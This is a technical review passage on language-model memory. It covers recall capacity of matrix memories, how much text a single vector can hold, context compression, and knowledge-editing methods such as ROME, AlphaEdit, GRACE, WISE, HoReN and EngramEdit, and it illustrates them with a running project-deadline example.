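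In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, Zhang (2026) recommends separating capacity from trainability. In a small recall experiment with gated linear attention, Zhang looked for the smallest memory that reached 90% accuracy. The median size grew eightfold when the number of pairs rose from eight to 24, much more than the S/32 rule would suggest. But the size needed for 24 pairs varied fourfold across five training runs, and near the threshold some runs succeeded while others failed. Plain linear attention succeeded only with the smallest number of pairs, although it was among the best in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests. Differences in training probably explain much of this disagreement.

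### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

The large recall figures come from layers trained specifically for recall, and language models with the same kind of memory use much less of it. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, then gave them a passage followed by its repetition. When predicting each token of the repetition, the models saw all the correct tokens before it. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model correctly predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was right about half the time, hardly more often than on a passage it had not seen before.

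After further training on copying, however, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens, which shows that its memory was large enough. This training damaged the model's general language ability, and its accuracy on unseen text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

One likely reason for the poor recall is that remembering specific associations rarely helps a model predict ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair of tokens that has already appeared in the same text, as when a first name is followed again by the same unusual surname. They therefore changed the training in two ways without enlarging the memory.

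First, the program copied passages averaging about 64 tokens to later points in the same text, until copies made up about 10% of the text. This raised the share of tokens that complete a rare pair to 2.86%.

The second change gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. The model predicts each token twice, once with the full text before it and once with only a short window of at most 512 tokens. If the full text makes the right token more than e (about 2.7) times as likely, the token's weight in the training error becomes that ratio, capped at 5. Otherwise the weight stays at 1. It also stays at 1 when the short window contains fewer than 128 tokens. For example, if the model gives "March" a probability of 0.4 with the full text and 0.1 with the short window, the weight is 4. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the weight is 1.

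In the next table, document extraction means finding a stated detail, such as the director's name on a film's web page. Perplexity is averaged over two collections of text, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Document extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, ordinary | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| with repeated sentences | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
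| with reweighting | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| with both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| with both from the start | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention, ordinary | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| with both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

The changes applied only to the last 20% of training, except where the table is marked "from the start". Repetition mainly improved extraction, while reweighting mainly improved question answering. Combining the two raised extraction by an average of 18.5 percentage points and question answering by 5.2 across four kinds of matrix memory. More repetition helped little further, and extraction was worse when copies made up 58% of the text than when they made up 22%.

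These gains show that ordinary training had left much of the memory unused. Softmax attention also improved, however, and was still well ahead of the matrix memories on extraction. Repetition also didn't help on every test. When a number was hidden in about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text and the prompt was a standard question, repetition lowered DeltaNet's accuracy from 24% to 11% and Gated DeltaNet's from 48% to 21%. Recalling a project deadline from a long conversation is a rather similar task.

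A different write rule may also use the same space better. Dutta (2026) points out in *CARVE* that the gates of most delta-rule models depend only on the incoming token, so they erase without information about the memory's contents. Dutta's model computes its gates partly from those contents. At 1.3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.90 to 15.72 and improved recall on several benchmarks.

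### What fits in an 8×8 memory

By the S/32 rule, one of δ-mem's 8×8 matrices, with 64 entries, would hold only two associations, such as the Heron and Kestrel deadlines.

A memory with eight-dimensional keys can store up to eight associations exactly, but only if their keys are perpendicular. In the recall task, the network has to assign keys in advance to all 4,096 possible tokens, not just the ones that will appear, and in eight dimensions most of those keys overlap considerably. δ-mem has the same problem because it has to compute a key for whatever the user says.

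The estimate of two requires little extrapolation in size, because the smallest memory that Lindqvist and Orvieto tested, four 8×8 matrices, held about eight pairs. The other differences are more serious. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained whole networks on random tokens, while δ-mem is added to a frozen model and stores ordinary language. Sentences about two deadlines probably have more similar keys than two random tokens, which would reduce capacity. But a fact with few possible values needs less space, so a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits instead of 12.

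If all 36 of δ-mem's matrices in Qwen3-4B stored different associations, the S/32 rule would give 72 associations in total, or 864 bits (108 bytes), about as much as a short sentence of plain text. Even under this generous assumption, the memory could not hold a separate answer to every question about a conversation in the LoCoMo benchmark, which has an average of 154 questions per conversation.

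The benchmark gains of Lei and colleagues therefore can't come mainly from stored facts. When the conversation is still in the context, a few bits can be enough to help a model find the answer there. For example, five bits can indicate which of 32 sessions is relevant. Lei and colleagues describe the memory's output as a signal that steers attention. The memory could also record the kind of task, which may partly explain the large gain in learning to classify from examples. Training the models to answer briefly probably contributed as well.

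The results for the version with four matrices per layer are consistent with this. It had room for four times as many associations, but its average score was a point lower than that of the one-matrix version that also writes at every token. On LoCoMo, it scored only 2.6 points higher. If stored facts had produced most of the gains, four times the space should have raised scores more. The low scores without the conversation in context also fit a memory that holds very few facts.

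A recall test on δ-mem would be more informative than the S/32 estimate. The system could store one, two, four or more random pairs of a project and a deadline, clear the context, and then be asked for each project's deadline. Comparing the number of correct answers with the number after zeroing the memory would show how many deadlines it can hold.

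## How much text one memory vector can hold

Yamada's Appendable Memory keeps everything in a single vector. Other systems place a few memory vectors before the question, and a model processes them as if they were words. The recall tests for matrix memories measure how much a trained network stores. For a single vector, researchers have also tried to find the most text it could hold if the system had almost unlimited time to write the text into it.

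### An upper bound

A vector of d numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(d×b) different settings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L different sequences of L tokens, and a model can reproduce any of them on demand only if each has a setting of its own. V^L therefore cannot exceed 2^(d×b), which gives

L ≤ d × b / log₂ V

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculate the maximum number of tokens that one input vector of a small Llama model can hold. Each input vector has 2,048 components of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits in total. A token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 16.97 bits, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens.

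This limit applies to arbitrary sequences. Prose is much more predictable, and a model of this size needs only about four bits per token to encode it, so the same vector could in principle hold about 8,000 tokens of prose. But the calculation assumes that the model can distinguish every setting of the vector, which is very optimistic.

### Fitting a vector to one text

To see how close a real model comes to the limit, Kuratov and colleagues did without a trained writer. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector before a text, and optimised the vector for that text alone:

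```
m = random vector
repeat up to 5,000 times:
    loss = 0
    for each token t in the text:
        loss = loss − log p(t | m, the tokens before t)
    change m by one gradient step to reduce the loss
    stop if the model predicts every token correctly
```

Each new text needs its own vector, and optimising that vector took between about a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100.

The researchers tried this on passages from old books and on random sequences of words. They also used fan fiction published after October 2024, which the models could not have seen in training. The results for fan fiction and books were nearly the same, so the models were not simply reciting books they already knew. The table gives the longest texts that each model reproduced with at least 99% of tokens correct:

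| Model | Numbers in the vector | Books, tokens | Random words, tokens | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 bits | 501 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 bits | 1,108 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits | 4,541 bits |

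Several vectors together hold almost proportionally more. With 16 of them, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

### Information gain

Counting tokens gives the vector credit for words the model would have guessed anyway. Information gain counts only what the vector adds:

information gain = Σ log₂ p(token | vector, earlier tokens) − Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

Suppose the model gives "March" a probability of 1/8 after "The Heron project is due on 14" without the vector, and 1/2 with it. Encoding the token then takes one bit instead of three, so the vector has contributed two bits. The vector can contribute almost nothing to a token that the model already predicts with 99% certainty.

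Information gain is the fairer measure because it depends much less on the kind of text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced twice as many tokens of prose as of random words, but the information gain differed by only 7%. Kuratov and colleagues also found that the gain is nearly constant for texts that are too long to fit, since the vector still reduces the total bits needed to encode them by about the same amount. One ordinary pass through a text is therefore enough to estimate whether it will fit. A list of invented project names and dates would need more bits per token than a novel, so fewer tokens of it would fit.

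The vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits. The gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of that, or 1.2 bits per number. This is roughly three times what the S/32 rule implies for trained matrix memories, though those memories write in a single pass. On disk, the vector takes up slightly more space than the text would as plain characters, but in the context it takes up one position instead of 1,568.

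Part of the capacity goes unused because many different vectors encode the same text, which leaves fewer for other texts. When Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same text from different random starts, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Capacity also depends heavily on the model that reads the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same size but very different capacities.

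### The last one per cent

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if its own predictions for them were wrong. Language models normally train this way because it lets them process all positions at once. When generating text, a model has to continue from its own output.

Suppose a vector stores a text that begins "The Heron project is due", and the model's first token is "A". With teacher forcing this is a single error, because the model then receives the correct word "The" and may well predict the rest correctly. In free generation, the model continues from "A" and may write an entirely different text.

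At 99% accuracy, about 16 of 1,568 tokens are wrong. If the errors fell at random, free generation would run for about a hundred tokens before the first error, and the chance of a flawless copy would be about one in seven million. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found a worse pattern when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy with teacher forcing was 99.1%, but the first two tokens were wrong in all 50 texts. In free generation, only 0.4% of tokens matched the original.

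Accuracy in free generation depends strongly on how close the vector is to perfect. In two other sets of runs, accuracy was 99.7% and 99.96% with teacher forcing, but 1.3% and 40% in free generation. The 40% is an average with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the model probably reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all. Some of the original vectors were very likely perfect too, but a limit of 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy does not mean that the model can write out all 1,568.

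### Progressive cramming

Tarasov and colleagues therefore required every token to be correct. Their method optimises a vector for the first token of a text until the model predicts it, then adds the second token and continues from the same vector, and so on. It stops when a new token takes more than 1,000 steps or the whole text more than 10,000. Surprising tokens tend to take more steps, so "14 March" would probably take more than "is due on".

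Under this stricter standard, one vector for Llama-3.1-8B held 1,438 tokens on average. That rose to 1,697 when the researchers restricted each vector to a 256-dimensional subspace fitted separately to each text. The restriction makes the optimisation easier, but the finished vector still has 4,096 numbers. The information gain was 4,391 bits without the restriction and 4,814 with it, so the earlier estimate of capacity was about right.

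Even these vectors do not always work in free generation. The main results list 100% accuracy for free generation, but an appendix reports only 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary decoding. The method accepts a token as soon as it has the highest score, even by a tiny margin. Ordinary decoding processes the text in growing pieces, so it adds numbers in a different order from training. The resulting rounding differences can change which token scores highest, and an early change then corrupts the rest of the text.

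Decoding with the same calculation as in training recovered most of the lost tokens. Another option is to train until each correct token leads by a clear margin. With a margin of 1 and extra weight on tokens that had not yet reached it, free generation was perfect, but the average length fell to 700 tokens, or 843 with the subspace. These figures are more realistic for a system that cannot control exactly how its model computes.

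Capacity also depends on how much of the model decodes the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and retrained it briefly. A vector held 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36.

### Harm to the model's other abilities

A vector that reproduces a passage perfectly can still lower a model's accuracy when the passage itself is also in the context. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). They placed the vector before the original text and counted only cases where the model reproduced the text perfectly with teacher forcing. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, where guessing would give 25%.

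An unfamiliar vector alone does not explain the decline. On MMLU, a set of exam questions here presented with five worked examples, a vector encoding the examples lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 48.1%, while a random vector lowered it only to 62.7%. When the vector also encoded the question, the model gave no valid answers. This result is less striking than it looks, because the vector is meant to make the model recite the text it encodes, and a model reciting the question is not answering it.

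To find where the harm arises, the researchers prevented Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the vector in selected layers. Blocking the first several of its 32 layers restored HellaSwag accuracy but left the model unable to reproduce the text. Blocking layers starting from the last one had little effect on HellaSwag accuracy until the blocked range reached the early layers. Some late layers attended heavily to the vector, but blocking any one of them changed very little. Two other models showed the same pattern.

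The early layers thus both extract the stored text and cause the harm, so choosing different layers can't prevent the harm without also losing the text. Changing how the vector is optimised may help. In one small test, Tarasov and colleagues also trained the vector to keep the model's internal vectors close to those that the real text produces. Coherent continuations rose from 8 to 10 out of 16, but 16 cases are too few to show much.

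### Finding a vector in one pass

These experiments show that vectors exist from which a frozen model can reproduce long texts. A usable memory also needs a way to find such a vector quickly. Minutes of optimisation might be acceptable in the background after a session, but the loss is computed over the whole text, so adding the new Heron date would require all the earlier text. The system would have to keep a copy of that text, and the vector would then save no storage.

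A network trained to write memory vectors can avoid optimising a vector for each text only if the right vectors follow a pattern it can learn. Two findings suggest that for a frozen model there is little such pattern. Kuratov and colleagues took pairs of vectors that each reproduced the same text perfectly and found that vectors on the line between them reproduced it with errors. A network that learned to imitate optimised vectors would tend to produce such averages. Tarasov and colleagues fitted one 256-dimensional subspace to 50 texts together, and a vector from it held 742 tokens in SmolLM2-1.7B. For 50 new texts, the best vectors they could find in the same subspace held 8.7 tokens on average.

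Networks trained to write memory vectors, usually called context compressors, typically turn a passage into a handful of vectors in one pass. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes several, including ICAE, in which an adapted copy of a language model writes the vectors and the original frozen model reads them. Kuratov and colleagues put ICAE's effective compression at four tokens per vector and the usual limit for lossless compression at about ten.

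Later systems store more than ten tokens per vector, but they also train the model that reads the vectors. In *Context Cascade Compression*, Liu and Qiu (2025) used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to compress each document page into 32 vectors, and trained a model with three billion parameters to repeat the text. Precision was 99.7% at about 21 tokens per vector and 93.3% at nearly 40. Source code seems to be harder to recover. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) reports a BLEU score of 84 for code recovered at four tokens per vector and 54 at sixteen.

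In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) went much further by training small writer and reader models only to reproduce text. The best pair recovered 99.6% of 256 tokens from a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The reader received only the vector, so teacher forcing did not inflate this figure. Badger's small language models needed roughly four bits per token for similar text, so the vector stored about one bit per number, close to what Kuratov and colleagues reached by optimisation.

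| Method | Writing | Reader | Tokens per vector | Tokens reproduced correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues | up to 5,000 steps | frozen Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 99%, with teacher forcing |
| Tarasov and colleagues | up to 10,000 steps | frozen Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 100% with teacher forcing, 68.5% in ordinary decoding |
| Tarasov and colleagues, with margin | up to 10,000 steps | frozen Llama-3.1-8B | 700 | 100% in free generation |
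| Liu and Qiu | one pass | trained language model | about 21 | 99.7% |
| Badger | one pass | small trained network | 256 | 99.6% |

One pass can therefore pack text quite densely into a vector. The hard part seems to be doing this for a frozen language model, which wasn't trained to read such vectors. The vectors that language models already compute can't be used instead. When Badger trained a network to recover 512 tokens from the last internal vector of an ordinary language model, the network got about 5% of them right, hardly more than with an untrained model.

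### Answering from a vector

A vector that contains a whole text may still be of little use for answering a question about it. If the Heron deadline is 1,400 tokens into a stored conversation, the model could recite everything up to that point and then read the date from its own output. This would be slow, and the recited text would fill the context again. A useful memory has to let the model retrieve the date without reciting the text before it.

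The optimised vectors do not seem to allow this. When Tarasov and colleagues removed the original text and left SmolLM2-1.7B with only the vector, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 34.6% on HellaSwag and from 36.7% to 22.9%, slightly below chance, on harder science questions. A poor result is understandable, because the vector was optimised for the first token of the passage to come next and the test put an answer there. But a memory has to work with whatever the user asks next.

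Badger's experiments suggest that readers need separate training to use a text-rich vector. A new reader that received both the vector and ordinary tokens at first gained nothing from the vector, apparently because predicting from the tokens alone was easier to learn. It began using the vector only after training to reproduce text without seeing the tokens. Training on copying and ordinary prediction together raised accuracy at copying a passage, given the correct earlier tokens, from 43.7% to 86.1%. Scores for answering questions about a single document rose only from 0.8 to 1.1 out of 100, although such small models would do badly on these questions in any case.

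Compressors can also be trained directly on questions. In *No Mean Feat*, Feldman and Artzi (2025) compared methods on reading comprehension and found that averaging the internal vectors of neighbouring tokens worked much better than using the usual compression tokens. GradMem, a later system by Kuratov and colleagues, still relies on optimisation but needs at most five steps, because the model has been trained for them. In its SQuAD test, however, GradMem stored only the sentences containing the answer, which are far shorter than the pages of text that a frozen model can reproduce from one vector.

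## Correcting and deleting individual facts

If the Heron deadline moves from 14 March to 21 March, a memory that still returns 14 March gives the user the wrong date, even if it can hold a whole conversation. Research on such corrections is called knowledge editing, which means changing a model's answers about a chosen fact without changing the rest of its behaviour.

### Four tests of an edit

For the changed Heron date, the usual tests look like this:

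| What the test checks | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer (efficacy or reliability) | When is the Heron project due? | 21 March |
| Rewordings (generalization) | By what date must we be finished with Heron? | 21 March |
| Unrelated answers (specificity or locality) | When is the Kestrel project due? | 2 April, as before |
| Consequences (often multi-hop questions) | How many days after Heron is Kestrel due? | 12 instead of 19 |

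*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as all the inputs whose right answer it affects, including rewordings of the edited question and questions about the edit's consequences. The difficult questions are those near the edge of the scope. For example, an edit to Heron's due date also affects the answer to "Is Heron still due on 14 March?", even though that answer is a yes or no rather than a date. "When is the Heron budget due for review?" shares most of its words with the edited question but is outside the scope.

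Some tests are lenient. On CounterFact, a collection of about 22,000 invented changes to facts, an edit usually passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model that gives the new date, 21 March, a probability of 3% and the old date, 14 March, 2% would pass, though it would probably not answer with either date. CounterFact's unrelated questions are about other subjects, so they would not show whether an edit to the Heron deadline had also changed the model's answer about who leads Heron.

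### Editing the weights

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write corrections into the weights themselves. They treat a matrix W in one of the model's feed-forward layers as a key-value memory. Cai and colleagues describe the procedure. The editor takes the vector k that enters this matrix at the last token of the subject, here "Heron". With all weights fixed, it uses gradient descent to find an addition δ to the output W k that makes the model give the new answer. It then solves for a change ΔW that produces the same output without the addition:

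(W + ΔW) k ≈ W k + δ

ROME makes this change for one fact at a time by adding the outer product of two vectors to the weight matrix, as the delta rule does. MEMIT edits many facts at once. AlphaEdit also requires the weight change ΔW to satisfy ΔW k₀ = 0 for the keys k₀ of a sample of existing knowledge, so that the layer's output for those keys stays the same.

These methods work well for a few facts, but the side effects of successive edits add up. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) applied long series of edits from ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, to Llama-3.1-8B. After 1,000 edits with ROME, the model scored 3% or less on the edited questions, their rewordings and unrelated questions. With AlphaEdit, it still scored 97% on the edited questions, but its score on unrelated ones fell from 74% after 1,000 edits to 65% after 2,000 and 3% after 5,000. Fang and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit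 protects a fixed sample of keys, which cannot include the keys that later edits add.

### Deciding when a correction applies

An editor that keeps corrections outside the original weights avoids this damage, but it has to test whether a stored correction applies to each question. Reworded questions still get the old answer if the test is too narrow, and answers to unrelated questions change if it is too broad.

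SERAC, a system by Mitchell and colleagues, stores corrections as text. When a question arrives, a trained classifier estimates the probability that each correction applies to it. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, usually small model answers the question with that correction as additional input. Otherwise the original model answers. SERAC needs no access to the original model's weights, but the second model limits the quality of its answers about edited facts.

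After ten corrections to a model with 770 million parameters, SERAC answered 98.6% of simple rewordings correctly and changed 0.9% of unrelated answers. On harder questions near the edge of the scope, the figures were 91.3% and 2.8%, and the classifier made most of the errors. In a fact-checking test, a classifier that compared one vector per sentence let corrections change 24.7% of the answers outside their scope. Processing each correction and question together reduced this to between 7.4% and 9.6%, but takes more computation. Numbers were a particular problem, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that single vectors may hardly distinguish "105,000 deaths" from "111,000 deaths". The dates 14 March and 21 March are at least as similar. SERAC gives the same result whatever order the corrections arrive in, so if it holds both Heron dates, nothing in its design gives priority to the later one.

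GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) present in *Aging with GRACE*, stores vectors and decides by distance. Each key is the vector that entered a chosen layer when the model gave a wrong answer, and each value is a vector trained to produce the right one. Every key also has a radius. If a new input's vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. The radii change as corrections arrive:

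```
d = distance from the new key to the nearest stored key
if d > radius of the stored key + r:
    add the new key with radius r
else if both have the same answer:
    enlarge the stored key's radius by r
else:
    set both radii to d/2 and add the new key
```

Suppose r is 1 and a rewording of the Heron question lies 0.9 from the Heron key, so it gets the right answer. If a correction about Kestrel then arrives at a distance of 1.5, both radii shrink to 0.75 and the Heron rewording no longer matches. Changing the Heron date is even more awkward, because if the user's question has the same wording as before, d is zero and both radii become zero. At best, the system then gives the new date only for exactly that wording.

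Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model. The model scored 96% (F1) on the edited questions, and its score on its original task fell only from 72% to 69%. GRACE needed only 137 entries because many edits were rewordings with the same answer. A larger initial radius covered more unseen rewordings but also interfered more with unrelated questions. The edits did not update related facts. After a correction about the latest pandemic in the United States, for example, the model's answer about the second-latest would stay the same.

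WISE (2024) stores all corrections in one side memory, a trainable set of parameters next to the frozen original weights. According to *LOKI* (2026), a router chooses between the two based on the activation pattern a question produces. To reduce interference, WISE trains groups of corrections in separate parts of the side memory and merges them afterwards. The side memory does not grow, so the corrections still share its limited space.

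Larimar (Das, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) stores a fact in one step, without gradient descent. An encoder turns the fact into a vector z, and Larimar computes a key w for it. The memory M is a matrix, usually with 512 rows, that minimises the total squared difference between wM and z over all stored facts. To answer a question, Larimar reads a vector from M and converts it into keys and values for every layer of the language model. Ten edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, took 1.7 seconds, compared with 13.9 for ROME and 19.3 for GRACE. But Das and colleagues first trained the encoder, memory and language model together, so Larimar cannot simply be attached to a finished model.

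Larimar also uses a detector to decide whether a question concerns a stored fact. One version compares the question with a list of sentence vectors, one for each fact, so the list grows with every fact even though the matrix does not. On single CounterFact edits to GPT-J, Larimar scored 99.6% on the edited prompts, 88.4% on rewordings and 80.4% on unrelated prompts, while ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. Storing two extra rewordings of each fact raised Larimar's score on new rewordings to 93.6%.

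### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of these early tests used invented facts, small models or at most a few thousand edits. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 questions about real changes to the Wikidata database between February and July 2024. The researchers tested five language models with seven or eight billion parameters. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. So did R-ROME, which was designed to prevent such a collapse (*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, 2026). WISE did not collapse, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model.

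Text retrieval did much better than any of the editors. The system stored each question with its answer, found the two stored questions most similar to the new one, and put them in the model's context with their answers. It answered almost all the edited questions correctly, 78.6% of the rewordings, and 66.2% of versions written in the style of a character such as a pirate. Retrieval at most doubled the time per answer. But accuracy on rewordings of older questions declined as the store grew, and retrieval hardly helped with questions about the consequences of a changed fact. For questions that combined two changed facts, the system found both in only about 10% of cases, and even then the models rarely combined them.

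Thede and colleagues did not test GRACE, SERAC or Larimar. Fang and colleagues included GRACE, WISE, the weight editor UltraEdit and their own system, HoReN, in their ZsRE comparison. The table gives scores in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

| Editor | Edited questions, 1,000 edits | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Overall, 1,000 edits | Overall, 10,000 edits |
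|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 97 | 92 | 74 | 87 | 8 |
| UltraEdit | 88 | 86 | 54 | 74 | 67 |
| GRACE | 99 | 5 | 100 | 37 | about 38 |
| WISE | 62 | 59 | 99 | 71 | 51 |
| HoReN | 99 | 93 | 99 | 97 | at least 93 |

GRACE stored nearly every correction and did not change unrelated answers, but it failed to apply the corrections to 95% of the rewordings. It had done better in tests by Hartvigsen and colleagues, where the edits already included other rewordings of the same facts.

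Fang and colleagues blame GRACE's low accuracy on rewordings on its measure of distance, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. The length varies with the wording, while the direction mostly reflects the fact. HoReN stores entries as GRACE does but compares only directions. In a test that changed nothing else, comparing only directions raised accuracy on rewordings from 7% to 33%. HoReN also moves each query a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of the stored keys, in which the keys most similar to the query count most. This step raised accuracy to 93%.

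When one key is clearly the most similar, the step raises its similarity from, say, 0.80 to about 0.84. That has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for a match, which Fang and colleagues set between 0.80 and 0.85 for Llama models. They kept the threshold fixed when they measured the gain, so lowering it might have produced some of the same gain.

HoReN's results were weaker on WikiBigEdit, where the unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. In series of 500 to 3,000 edits, it scored 75% to 77% on rewordings and 63% to 68% on unrelated questions. An assistant that handles several project deadlines would often face such questions. HoReN also keeps the old entry when a correction contradicts it. Two Heron dates stored under the same wording would have identical keys, and its matching rule could not be used to select the newer one.

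Other comparisons found the same for GRACE but not for WISE. After 2,000 edits in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), GRACE disturbed unrelated answers least but did poorly on rewordings. The same paper calls SERAC unsuitable for successive edits because of catastrophic forgetting. SERAC's stored text cannot be forgotten, so the problem is presumably in its trained components. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), WISE scored 97.2% on the edited prompts after 10,000 CounterFact edits to a Llama 3 model, but only 22.5% on rewordings. In the ZsRE tests, both scores declined together. The benchmark evidently affects how WISE fails, but WISE did not reliably apply its corrections to reworded questions in either case.

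### EngramEdit

EngramEdit, which Cai and colleagues presented in October 2026, stores corrections in a language model's N-gram table. It changes the pretrained entries that the model reads from this table and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The software does this by keeping the original table and adding a separate vector for each edited N-gram to the table's output. Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in its N-gram table.

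To store a correction, the model first writes four rewordings of the original prompt. The system then finds one addition to the table's output that makes the model give the new answer for all of them. Finally, it divides this addition among the N-grams of two, three and four tokens that end with the subject. It does this for a hundred or more facts at once by minimising

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of B is the change one wording needs, and each row uⱼ of U is the change to one N-gram. A records which N-grams each wording uses. The penalty λⱼ is larger for N-grams that are short or common.

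In "When is the Heron project due?", the relevant N-grams are "Heron project", "the Heron project" and "is the Heron project". If the penalties depend only on length, they are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06. When the correction is computed for this wording alone, the three N-grams receive 8%, 31% and 57% of the required change. This protects other sentences that contain "Heron project", but a rewording that shares only those two words gets little of the correction. When several wordings share "Heron project", solving for them jointly gives that N-gram a larger share of the change. The generated rewordings can also add N-grams such as "with Heron", which extends the correction to questions worded differently.

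After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, EngramEdit scored 99.5% on the edited prompts, 97.0% on rewordings and 85.2% on unrelated prompts. The unedited model had scored 86.8% on the unrelated prompts. Without generated rewordings, EngramEdit's score on new rewordings was 75.0%. Removing the penalty lowered the average of the three scores only from 93.9% to 93.4%, while solving for each wording separately lowered it to 77.4%.

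Cai and colleagues continued to 5,000 successive edits on both CounterFact and ZsRE, each time testing all the facts edited so far. EngramEdit's scores on edited prompts stayed high, and it kept a clear lead on reworded prompts. On CounterFact, the average score on six general tests stayed above 96% of its original value, although the score on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning fell more. The edits affected unrelated facts somewhat more than these averages suggest. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, the model gave wrong answers to about one in eight of the unrelated questions it had originally answered correctly.

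EngramEdit also made some progress on consequences. Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 cases of MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions combine two to four facts, at least one of them changed. The table compares EngramEdit with ordinary fine-tuning of selected weights:

| Facts to combine | EngramEdit, direct answer | EngramEdit, with reasoning | Fine-tuning, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
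| 2 | 9.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

Reasoning helps because the model writes down the intermediate facts. If the user asks when Anna's project is due, the question contains no Heron N-gram, but the intermediate step "Anna leads the Heron project" does. Most answers were still wrong, even though a case counted as correct if the model got any one of several versions of its question right. The comparison left out text retrieval and editors that keep corrections outside the model, so it does not show whether EngramEdit would outperform them.

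### Surface compliance

A model can pass an edit test and still fail to use the new fact when the question takes another form. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this surface compliance in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, a study of the weight editors AlphaEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit. They edited 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. UltraEdit scored 89.9% with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each next one, but 58.5% when the model had to write the whole answer itself. AlphaEdit fell from 96.2% to 78.0%.

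Gu and colleagues then had the model choose between its original answer and the new one, in some tests with a third option for being uncertain. The unedited model chose the new answer in 33.7% of cases, compared with 37.3% after editing with UltraEdit, 41.9% with RLEdit and 79.4% with AlphaEdit. UltraEdit and RLEdit had therefore changed what the model wrote much more than what it chose. AlphaEdit's edits worked in both formats, so editing weights does not necessarily produce surface compliance, but AlphaEdit also did the most damage to general abilities.

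Text in the context easily overrode the edits. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the original answer, AlphaEdit's score fell from 79.4% to 5.9%. An old message with the 14 March deadline could therefore override an edit to 21 March. The drop doesn't prove that the edit was superficial, since a model should usually follow the text it has been given.

Changing the same facts repeatedly caused further errors. The researchers replaced the new answers with false ones and then restored them, as when a deadline moves and later moves back. After the last round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the restored answer in 56.8% of cases, down from 79.4% after the first round.

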